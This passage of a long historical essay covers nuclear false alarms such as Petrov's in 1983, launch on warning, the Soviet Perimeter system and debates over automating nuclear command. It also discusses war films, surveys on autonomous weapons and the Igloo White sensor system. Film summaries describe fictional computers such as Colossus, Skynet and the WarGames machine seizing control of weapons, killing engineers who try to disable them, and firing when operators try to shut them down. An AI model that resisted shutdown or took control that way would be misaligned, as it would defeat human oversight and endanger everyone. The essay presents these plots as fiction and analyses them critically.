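The Soviet alarm of 1983 came at a tense time. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was to avoid missing Western preparations for a nuclear strike. In 1983 senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its autumn exercises as cover for such a strike. On 1 September, before the alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

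Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new warning satellites. The screen showed one missile launched from the United States and then four more, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The satellites were designed to detect the glow of rocket exhaust near the edge of the earth. Soviet investigators later concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as exhaust.

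Petrov doubted the warning because an American first strike would have used hundreds of missiles, to destroy Soviet forces before they could reply. Five would only have provoked retaliation. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he knew was new. Soviet radars had detected nothing, although this was weak evidence in the first minutes, when real missiles would still have been below their horizon. He reported a false alarm. By his own account, this took him about five minutes, and he thought he had only a fifty-fifty chance of being right. Klare (2020) writes in *‘Skynet’ Revisited* that Petrov waited before informing his superiors, but Petrov recalled holding a telephone in one hand while the alarm was still going on.

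Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He had no authority to start a nuclear war, though he is often called the man who refused to start one. When a citizens' group gave him an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations objected that no single officer could have caused a launch, because a launch required confirmation from several sources. But if Petrov had reported the warning as real, his superiors would have had only minutes left, and nobody knows whether they would have waited for the radars to confirm it. Most of what we know about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave after the Soviet Union collapsed.

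### How often an alarm is real

Petrov's doubt also makes sense mathematically. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on any given day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a real attack, that the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them but also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

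Attacks are so much rarer than false alarms that nearly every alarm is false. This surprises people because the system rarely misses an attack and gives a false alarm less than once in two and a half years.

The officer's other information can greatly change the odds. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and that the two sensors' errors are independent.

| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
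|---|---|
| One alarm on an ordinary day | 1% |
| One alarm, and the second sensor also reports an attack | 91% |
| One alarm, and the second sensor should have seen an attack but did not | 0.01% |
| One alarm on a day when the chance of an attack was already 1 in 100 | 91% |

The third row roughly describes the situation of the American officers in 1979 and 1980 after they had checked the satellites and radars. Slemon's question about Khrushchev instead gave a reason to assume a lower chance of attack before taking the radar into account.

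The last row is the most worrying, because nobody can measure the chance of an attack on a particular day. A leader convinced that the enemy is about to strike will estimate that chance as high, and the same calculation will then support believing the alarm. The second row also holds only if the sensors fail independently. In 1979 the same false attack appeared at several command posts, but all of them had received it from NORAD, so their agreement was no evidence that the attack was real.

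False indications were in fact far more common than in the example. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every four days, at which officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. Only four went on to the next stage, with more senior officers. No alarm had ever reached the final stage, which included the president.

Officers judged all four famous alarms correctly, but this is weak evidence that people are reliable. Officers with a one in five chance of misjudging each alarm would still have a 41 per cent chance of getting all four right.

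### Launch on warning

False alarms are most dangerous if a government plans to launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed.

Supporters of this policy point out that the enemy knows the positions of missiles in underground silos. If a country has 1,000 of these missiles and an attack would destroy 900, a president who waits for proof will lose most of his force. The first warheads might also kill him or cut his communications. Supporters add that the policy makes an attack less likely, since an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has little reason to try.

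Opponents reply that submarines make the haste unnecessary. If the country has another 500 missiles at sea, it will still have 600 after the attack, enough to devastate any enemy. But a launch in response to a false alarm starts the war that the missiles were meant to prevent. With the invented odds above, a president who launched on a single unconfirmed alarm would make this mistake 99 times out of 100.

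The president would also have little time to find out whether an alarm was false. Gates put the time for a decision at three to seven minutes. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes an alarm in October 1979, when a radar appeared to have detected a submarine missile off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning and later wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had actually detected an old piece of rocket falling out of orbit.

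Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later critic of the system, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American planners made launching under attack a standard option. Earlier plans had put more weight on confirming an attack before launching. A computer professional challenged launch on warning in court in the 1980s, but the United States has kept the option. Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

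### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried that American missiles might kill them before they could give any order. In the early 1980s their engineers built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after such an attack, later known as the Dead Hand. Mason (2014), in *50 Years Later “Dr. Strangelove” Remains a Must-See Film*, dates a test of the system to November 1984 and notes that the Soviet Union kept the system secret, like the doomsday machine in the film.

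Most researchers accept an account of Perimeter that comes largely from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* and from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system. In this account, people first had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, ground shocks and radiation, while other equipment checked whether the lines to the high command still worked. If there had been explosions and the lines were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast launch orders to the missiles in their silos as they flew over the country.

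The detection, the communication checks and the last transmission were automatic, but after the checks, people had to launch the command rockets. Accounts disagree about how much freedom these people had. The National Security Archive writes that they "could launch" the rockets, and Klare that they were authorised to start retaliation without further instruction. Both descriptions allow that an officer could refuse, but an officer who saw that Moscow was silent and that nuclear weapons had exploded might have treated the launch as a duty, and may have been trained to do so. Some popular accounts omit the officers and describe a computer that could fire the missiles by itself. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

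Perimeter's present state is also uncertain. The National Security Archive says that the system may have operated into the early 1990s and that only Russian documents could settle its later history. Klare cites Russian media reports that it still exists and uses some form of artificial intelligence. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that it was still on duty.

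Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who is sure his country can retaliate even after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, and can wait to see whether anything explodes. More automation at one stage of nuclear command can therefore give people more time at another. This argument applies only to a system that waits for explosions, though, and keeping Perimeter secret weakened it as a deterrent, as Yarynich told his superiors.

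### Whether to automate nuclear command

The American debate revived in 2019, when Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that decision time had become too short for the existing system. They wrote that the United States might need a system based on artificial intelligence, "with predetermined response decisions", that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces itself. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, rejected the idea at once.

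Klare sets out the reasons for more automation. Some new missiles could reach their targets in as little as five minutes, and commanders receive more sensor data than they can read. Software might sort this data faster and distinguish false warnings from real ones. The four alarms partly support this argument. A program that required both satellites and radars to detect an attack would have rejected the warnings of 1979 and 1980. In 1983 it would have waited for radar confirmation instead of depending on one officer's hunch.

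But such a rule covers only the errors that the people who wrote it expect, and each of these alarms surprised the designers. The June 1980 fault was in equipment that passed on the results after the data had been analyzed, so a better analysis program would not have helped. Klare adds that machines judge intentions and context badly, that hackers could deceive them, and that there are no records of real nuclear attacks for them to learn from, a point Wiener made in 1960. Officers might also trust a very good system too much. Klare describes a "flash war", in which each side's software mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack and responds with precautions of its own.

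Much therefore depends on what the software does. A program that shows officers reasons to doubt an alarm could give them more time, as long as they can still see the sensor data themselves. A program that launches missiles removes the stage at which people caught the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

### Pledges of human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement China had made with the United States. Russia had made no comparable pledge by then.

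In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence act to make it American policy that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A stricter bill of 2023 would have denied funds for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

These commitments remain national policies and political promises, and no treaty in force in 2026 obliges a nuclear power to keep a person in the loop. In late 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of artificial intelligence in nuclear command. The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 review because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information a leader relies on to make it. A government could honor the statement and still replace the officer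 who does Petrov's job with software.

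## Films about machines and war, from Fail-Safe to Slaughterbots

In the 1960s, far more people came across the idea of accidental nuclear war in paperbacks and cinemas than in Wiener's articles. In the first of these stories, a faulty component or a deranged general launches bombers that nobody can call back. In later films, a computer given control of the weapons takes power for itself. In a 2017 campaign video, small drones kill whomever their buyers choose. The faults differ from story to story, and in some of the best known, the machine does exactly what its makers built it to do.

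### A burnt-out component in Omaha

*Fail-Safe*, a novel by the American political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, came out in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. In it, radar picks up an unidentified aircraft, and American bombers fly as a precaution to their fail-safe points, positions outside Soviet territory where they wait for an order to attack or go home. The aircraft turns out to be an off-course airliner. Meanwhile, a condenser, a small electrical part, burns out at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command in Omaha. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) traces how this tiny failure leads to a hydrogen bomb being dropped on Moscow.

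In Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe* (1964), an equipment fault sends one group of bombers a valid order to attack, and Soviet jamming stops the crews from checking it by radio. The crews are trained to ignore anything they hear over the radio once they pass the fail-safe point, because an enemy could imitate the president's voice. The president and the lead pilot's wife both plead with the pilot over the radio, but he flies on. The essay *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)* treats the obedient crews as an extension of the faulty equipment, since they too carry out a program that allows no deviation.

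Nobody in *Fail-Safe* decides to attack Moscow. The only person with a real choice is the president, who orders an American bomber to destroy New York to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident.

### From *Red Alert* to *Dr. Strangelove*

Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* was released in January 1964, months before *Fail-Safe*. Kubrick and the British novelist Peter George had sued over the resemblance between *Fail-Safe* and George's book *Red Alert*. After a settlement, Columbia released both films.

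George was a Royal Air Force officer who published *Red Alert* in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant. According to Lindley (2009), in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, a bomber roared over an American base in England and shook a coffee cup to the floor, and someone remarked that the Third World War would start that way. George wrote the book in three weeks. In it, a dying American general orders his bombers to attack because he believes a surprise blow will bring lasting peace. His superiors recall all the surviving bombers except one with a damaged radio. The president offers the Soviet Union an American city in exchange for the one it is about to lose, but the last bomb misses its target and there is no war.

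Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, gave away about four dozen copies of the novel and reviewed it in an article on accidental war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Stanley Kubrick’s doomsday machine and ‘Dr. Stangelove’*, Kubrick found the book through this review in 1960. He, George and Schelling then spent an afternoon working on a plot. Missiles were becoming more important, so the three tried to start the war with them, but they could not make the plot work. Lindley explains that only bombers left enough time for the scenes in the president's war room. Both films of 1964 therefore show presidents with a couple of hours to argue, though real presidents would soon not have that long.

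In the finished film General Jack D. Ripper, who thinks that fluoride in drinking water is a communist plot, orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. He can do so because Plan R lets a lower commander order retaliation if an attack has cut off the leaders in Washington. The president had approved the plan so that the Soviet Union could not hope to escape retaliation by destroying Washington first. To guard against false messages from the enemy, the bombers' radios accept only messages that begin with a secret code, which Ripper has chosen. Lindley points out that each precaution seems sensible alone, but together they make Ripper's order nearly impossible to reverse.

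A British officer works out the code, and all but one of the surviving bombers turn back. A Soviet missile has wrecked the last bomber's radio, so its crew don't hear the recall and drop their bomb. People have made every decision so far, but the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine, a set of buried bombs that will cover the earth in radioactive dust if a nuclear attack triggers it. Nobody can switch it off. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that this is essential because the threat is convincing only if the process "rules out human meddling". He then asks why the Soviet leaders kept the machine secret, since it can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it.

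The machine works as designed. Its builders wanted to prevent an attack and gave it a rule for responding to one, but the rule made no exception for an attack that the American president was trying to stop.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

The idea of an automatic doomsday machine came from Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he imagined a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to a device that could destroy all human life. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set off the device.

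Kahn used the machine to test a common view of deterrence. Once an enemy has destroyed a country's cities, the country gains little by retaliating, so the enemy may doubt that it will. Lindley describes two ways a government can make the threat believable again. It can make retaliation automatic, as the film's doomsday machine does, or it can give up some control over its forces, as Plan R does, so that the enemy can never be sure who might fire.

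Kahn listed six qualities of a good deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. A doomsday machine does very well on the first four. He rejected it because a single failure would kill everyone, and no government could limit the damage or call off the attack. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without the machine there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills 100 million people, an average of one million deaths a year. The machine cuts the yearly chance of an attack to 0.01 per cent, but there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that it goes off by mistake. Either event now kills three billion people, roughly the world's population in 1960. The chance of catastrophe has fallen by almost nine-tenths, but the average number of deaths has risen to 3.3 million a year.

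Kahn wrote that nearly everyone he told about the doomsday machine rejected it. The exceptions were some scientists and engineers who were fixated on making deterrence as effective as possible. Wiener expected the same error from whoever wrote the rules of a war game. Readers often missed the rejection, and Hong finds that most took Kahn's discussion of doomsday machines and accidents as a sign that machines alone could start a nuclear war.

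According to Hong, Kahn estimated that a nuclear war would kill 40 to 80 million American civilians and argued that, with proper preparation, the survivors could soon restore something close to their old standard of living. In the two films of 1964, he was a model for Strangelove and for Professor Groeteschele, the adviser in *Fail-Safe* who calmly works out how many people will die in New York. In *Dr. Strangelove*, General Turgidson promises "no more than ten to twenty million killed, tops" when he urges the president to follow up Ripper's attack.

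### The Air Force and Sidney Hook reply

*Dr. Strangelove* opens with a notice giving the Air Force's position that its safeguards would prevent the events shown in the film, and *Fail-Safe* closes with a similar notice. The Air Force lent aircraft and a base to *A Gathering of Eagles* (1963), a drama about the disciplined bomber crews of Strategic Air Command.

Under the real safeguards, bombers on alert turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue, which more than one member of the crew had to confirm. A broken radio would therefore send them home. The plot of *Fail-Safe* depends on a much less likely failure, in which a faulty part produces a valid order by chance.

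The Air Force's assurance was a weaker answer to *Dr. Strangelove*, where the order comes from a man with the authority to send it. Documents declassified decades after the film showed that President Eisenhower had secretly allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. These officers ranked well above Ripper, who commands a single base, but Plan R worked on the same principle.

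The best-known critic of *Fail-Safe* was Sidney Hook, a New York University philosopher and firm anti-communist, who published a booklet called *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* in 1963. Burdick and Wheeler had written in their preface that the laws of probability made an accident like the one in their novel eventually certain. Hook attacked this claim and feared that readers who believed it would turn against nuclear deterrence.

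He was right that it doesn't follow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an accidental war is 1 in 1,000 every year. The chance of at least one such war is then about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if engineers learn from each fault and halve the yearly chance every ten years, the total chance never exceeds about 2 per cent, however long the weapons exist. We can't tell from probability alone which case applies. Burdick and Wheeler expected the risk to grow because the defence system was becoming more complicated.

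The false alarm of June 1980 gave some support to both sides of the argument over whether Fail-Safe was plausible. The failing circuit at NORAD was uncomfortably similar to the burnt-out condenser in the story, but it produced only a warning, which officers rejected. For their plot to work, Burdick and Wheeler had to make the fault bypass any such officers and send an order directly to the bomber crews.

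### Computers in command: *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator*

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, the American president hands control of the country's nuclear missiles to a computer called Colossus. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. The president says this will make the country safer because a computer feels no fear or anger. Colossus soon detects a similar computer in the Soviet Union and demands to be connected to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles, and the governments give in too late to save one of the targets. Engineers then try to disable the warheads under cover of routine maintenance, but Colossus notices and sets off warheads in their silos. It announces that it was built to prevent war and will now do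 so by ruling mankind.

Hong reads the film as a story about a machine that develops an independent intelligence and enslaves its makers. The film also fits Wiener's argument about objectives. Forbin asked for an end to war but forgot to ask that people remain free, and once he had sealed the mountain he could not correct the mistake.

*WarGames* (1983) opens with an Air Force test in which 22 per cent of missile crews fail to launch when given an order they believe is real. An official proposes to take the men "out of the loop", and the government replaces the crews with a computer at NORAD that has spent years playing war games against itself. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, connects to it by telephone and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, playing the Soviet side. The simulated attack appears on NORAD's screens as a real one, much as test data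 had in November 1979.

Lightman stops playing, but the computer keeps showing the officers a Soviet attack while it searches for the codes that would let it launch the missiles itself. The officers dare not unplug it, because the silos are set to fire if they lose its signal, as they would if NORAD were destroyed. The general in command accepts that the attack may be an illusion and waits, and the bases that were supposedly destroyed answer the telephone. Lightman then sets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win, and it draws the same conclusion about nuclear war.

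Wiener had wanted a machine that would indicate when not to push the button, and the computer in *WarGames* becomes one after a few seconds of practice. It does so only because its scoring rule counts mutual destruction as a game nobody wins. If it had been scored on enemy losses minus its own, as in the invented war game described earlier, more practice would have made it more likely to fire.

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a computer called Skynet has taken over a future American defence network. A soldier from that future explains that the military connected it to everything and trusted it to run everything, but it came to see all people as a threat and started a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that its operators panicked and tried to switch it off, and that Skynet fired at Russia because it knew the Russians would fire back. Skynet has enemies and a will of its own, which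 makes it the closest of the machines in these films to the genie that Samuel mocked.

Most of the first film is about a humanoid robot that Skynet sends back to 1984 to kill a woman, Sarah Connor. The robot looks up her name in the telephone directory and starts killing every Sarah Connor listed. In the ICRC's terms, it has a target profile that fits too many people. This way of choosing targets is closer to the present worry about autonomous weapons than anything Skynet does, but audiences remember the robot's metal skeleton and red eyes.

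### Reagan's question

*WarGames* is the clearest case of a film that affected policy. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyber war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. At a White House meeting on nuclear weapons a few days later, he put aside his notes and told the plot to advisers and members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

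The inquiries that followed led to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. It made protecting government computers and communications a national policy and gave a leading role to the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service. Members of Congress objected to giving an intelligence agency power over civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that returned responsibility for most of those computers to a civilian body.

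*WarGames* was one of several causes. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND whom the film's writers had consulted, had warned in 1967 that computers with outside connections were open to intrusion. In the summer of 1983, newspapers also reported that a group of young people in Milwaukee had broken into computers at several institutions, including the nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos. The film brought a problem that specialists already understood to the attention of the president, who could order the whole government to deal with it. In Congress, a 1984 House committee report on computer crime cited the film as a realistic picture of what a home computer with a telephone connection could do.

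The directive covered teenagers and spies who break into computers, but it did not cover replacing missile crews with a machine, the decision that makes Lightman's intrusion so dangerous in the film.

### *Slaughterbots*

*Slaughterbots*, a video about eight minutes long, appeared in November 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute showed it that month at the CCW meeting in Geneva, and it soon had more than two million views online.

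In *Slaughterbots*, an executive on a stage presents a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive, enough to pierce a skull. He boasts that a $25 million order will buy enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder members of Congress and student activists whom they have identified through social media. The drones follow their instructions without error. People choose the victims by name or description, and the drones find and kill them. Russell said he wanted to replace the *Terminator* picture of autonomous weapons with something more realistic.

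Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, replied in December 2017. In the extract published by CNAS (2017), he called the video "very much science fiction" and complained that its polish hid leaps of logic. He argued that every weapon meets a countermeasure, that the American government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down or trap small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop those in the video. He added that a treaty would not prevent terrorists from building crude weapons of their own, and might not even cover these drones, because they hit only their users' intended targets.

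Russell replied in January 2018, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They argued mainly that autonomous weapons can become weapons of mass destruction because they are scalable. Using 10,000 remotely piloted drones at once requires about 10,000 pilots, but autonomous drones require none. They also argued that Scharre's doubts about a ban contradicted the historical record, and called it wishful thinking to expect more security from an arms race without rules.

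Each side was partly right about defence. A Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram charge on a model head in April 2018 and found that a victim would have very little chance of surviving, so the weapon was plausible. Chicken wire can protect a doorway or a parked vehicle, but people in a city have to go outside. The layered defences Scharre had in mind might stop most of a swarm, but if they stopped 95 per cent of 10,000 drones, 500 would still get through. Whether that counts as mass destruction depends on how many drones an attacker can buy and launch unnoticed, which neither side could know in 2018.

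Scharre's doubt about the treaty is harder to answer. Under the American directive, a drone sent to kill everyone who fits a description is autonomous, but one sent to kill a named senator is arguably semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The video shows both kinds of killing, and killing the senator would be murder regardless of any agreement in Geneva.

### What films do to opinion

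People who favour autonomous weapons have often blamed the public's hostility to such weapons on films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested this claim by surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They described the results in Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. They gave people a list of popular science-fiction films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied the wording, calling the weapons "killer robots" for some people and "autonomous weapons" for others.

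Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition further among the most devoted fans. Few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans dislike these weapons for moral and practical reasons of their own.

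The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a small one. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference between the halves is about six percentage points. The link with watching a lot of science fiction is only a correlation, and may exist because people who already distrust machines enjoy films about machines that get out of control. The experiment tested the effect of a reminder in a questionnaire, so it cannot measure how forty years of such films have affected everybody, including people who have not seen them.

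Other kinds of context change opinion more. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, reported two survey experiments in which Americans read different descriptions of the situation before answering. Support for developing the weapons rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and willingness to use them rose when they read that this would protect American troops.

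Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. Her 2013 survey had found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. She argued that Horowitz had told people how the weapons could be useful and left out the moral objections, so a rise in support was to be expected. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that he had set out to learn how political framing would affect opposition, and that decades of research had found similar effects on other issues. The two results are compatible, because most people dislike the idea when they hear it without context but some accept it when they hear what the weapons might be good for.

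Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that whether a person's opinion is likely to change depends on how strong their moral conviction is, and on whether they object to the weapon's nature or to its likely results. Someone who fears that a drone will hit the wrong house might change their mind if tests show that it seldom does, but the tests will not matter to someone who thinks no machine should ever kill a human being. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, also from 2026, points out that many of the earlier American experiments described the targets as terrorists, which may have artificially raised approval.

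*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest of the recent surveys, which covers 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked them how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite pictures to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country. Most of the variation was between people within each country, and only about 5 per cent was between countries.

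Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about films, but they found that people who worried more about AI were slightly more favourable to military AI, other things being equal, even to the system that kills without human intervention. If fear of something like Skynet drove opposition to military AI, the most worried people should have been the most opposed. The researchers measured worry with four questions, including one about losing control of our lives to AI and one about threats to the existence of humanity. They suggest that some people may want their own army to have AI because they think it is dangerous. By far the best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society in general. People with a moral objection to lethal machines were no less favourable to military AI as a whole, but they were less favourable to the fully autonomous system.

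### The complaint about Terminator pictures

Newspapers have often illustrated reports on the treaty talks with a still from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons accuse campaigners of using such images to frighten people. Carpenter mostly blames the media and independent bloggers in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, an early post in her series on the subject. The campaign groups did put "killer robots" in their coalition's name, and Carpenter found that the phrase helped attract press coverage but did not make the public more hostile.

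Scharre and Russell, who disagreed about *Slaughterbots*, agree that the *Terminator* image misleads. The presenter of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast told Scharre that films lead us to imagine machines turning against their creators. Scharre answered that nobody expects robots to build and launch other robots soon, and that someone is always involved at some level. The question, he said, is where in the process that person stands. A picture of a metal skeleton with a rifle leaves the person out. A mine or a ship's gun can kill the wrong people without being conscious, but the picture suggests that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious.

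Interviews can detect slower effects of this kind better than a survey experiment. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021 and 2022 and half after ChatGPT appeared. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, and separately asked what the student expected. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it themselves.

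Most of the students did not believe the films. They thought the films greatly exaggerated a little truth, and that anything like them was one or two centuries away. But they could describe a war against robots in detail, while the good futures they imagined seldom went beyond better health care and machines that do the housework. The sample is small and the questions were not about weapons, so the results may not apply to the Geneva debate. Still, Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it sounds like the plot of a film, an effect that neither campaigners nor their critics had in mind.

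## The electronic battlefield in Vietnam and Laos, 1967 to 1972

In December 1967, the US Air Force began using computers to find targets for its bombers in Laos. The system, later called Igloo White, used sensors to pick up the noise and vibration of North Vietnamese trucks. Officers in Thailand sent aircraft to bomb the stretch of road where they expected the trucks to be. The officers decided on each attack, but they usually had only the sensors' signals to go on.

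Trucks carried supplies to the war in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths through Laos and Cambodia. Bombing North Vietnam had not stopped them. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, to study a barrier instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes their proposal for a barrier across Vietnam to stop people and another of mines and sensors in Laos to stop vehicles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed an earlier version, and McNamara ordered work to begin without waiting for their opinion of the new one.

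The Marines were assigned the part in Vietnam but never finished it. In January 1968 its sensors were sent to Khe Sanh, a Marine base under siege, where they detected enemy troops gathering to attack. The base's commander, Colonel David Lownds, told the Senate that his casualties would have almost doubled without the sensors, according to *U.S. Sensor Technology in the Vietnam War*, a government fact sheet from the Vietnam War Commemoration. The part in Laos became Igloo White.

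### From the sensor to the bomb

Most of the sensors were either microphones or seismic detectors, which respond to vibrations in the ground. Some microphones came down by parachute and hung in the trees. The most common seismic detector fell like a dart and buried itself, leaving only an antenna visible that looked like a weed.

*Air & Space Forces Magazine* puts the network at some 20,000 sensors, but *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, gives a maximum of about 700 in the dry season of 1969–70 and just over 800 in the next. The figure of 20,000 makes sense as a total for the whole war, because the batteries ran down within weeks and aircraft had to keep dropping replacements. Aircraft dropped about 3,400 sensors in six months of 1968, according to figures in *Igloo White* (Caine 1970), a once-secret Air Force report.

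The signals were too weak to reach the control centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled within range of the sensors and relayed them. The centre had two IBM 360-65 computers, among the most powerful of their time. The table shows the stages of Commando Bolt, a type of night attack that began in November 1969.

| Step | What the equipment did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the sensors | A camera photographed each drop | A committee chose the place, the US ambassador to Laos approved it, a pilot dropped the sensors, and staff worked out where they had landed |
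| Detecting movement | The sensor sent a radio signal | Nothing |
| Relaying the signal | Radios on an aircraft passed it to the computers | A crew flew the aircraft and could read the signals themselves if the link failed |
| Interpreting the signal | The computer displayed how often each sensor had responded in each minute | An analyst judged whether trucks had caused the pattern, and could have a specialist listen through a microphone |
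| Choosing the target | The computer estimated when the trucks would reach points fixed in advance | A fighter pilot and an intelligence officer decided whether, where and when to attack |
| Bombing | Radio navigation gave the aircraft its position | The crew flew to the point and dropped the bombs |
| Assessing the result | Cameras photographed the road, often the next morning | The crew reported what they had seen, and analysts studied the photographs |

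Wind, thunder, rain and frogs could all set off a sensor, so a single signal meant little. An analyst could learn much more from a row of sensors. If two sensors stood 500 metres apart and the second responded 90 seconds after the first, something was moving along the road at 20 kilometres an hour and would reach a point five kilometres further on in 15 minutes. A line the officers called the "worm" moved along a map of the road on their screens at the calculated speed. Caine gives the example of a truck due at a point called Echo at 36 minutes past the hour. The officers would request bombs on Echo for that minute.

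The aircraft generally dropped cluster bombs, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. By Caine's figures, the bombs covered about 900 metres of road and 335 metres on either side, or some 60 hectares. At 20 kilometres an hour, a truck could be 80 seconds early or late and still be inside the area. Brigadier General William Evans, who spoke for the Air Force on sensors, explained in 1971 that "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets". The aircraft therefore bombed the zone where the trucks had to be, and the bombs fell equally on anyone else there.

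The Air Force also tried to take the crew out of the relay aircraft, which carried 15 to 22 people. It bought a small plane that a controller on the ground could fly by radio, but it put a pilot in the cockpit on every operational flight. In 1971 the Air Force dropped the remote control to save money, since a pilot was always aboard. The pilots wanted to keep the remote control because the controller could bring them home if their oxygen failed and they passed out.

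One part of Igloo White, its small mines, did attack without a person's decision. Aircraft scattered them around some of the sensors to stop traffic and prevent tampering. The mines were autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition and were among the simplest devices in the system. Caine reports that they had proved relatively ineffective by July 1968.

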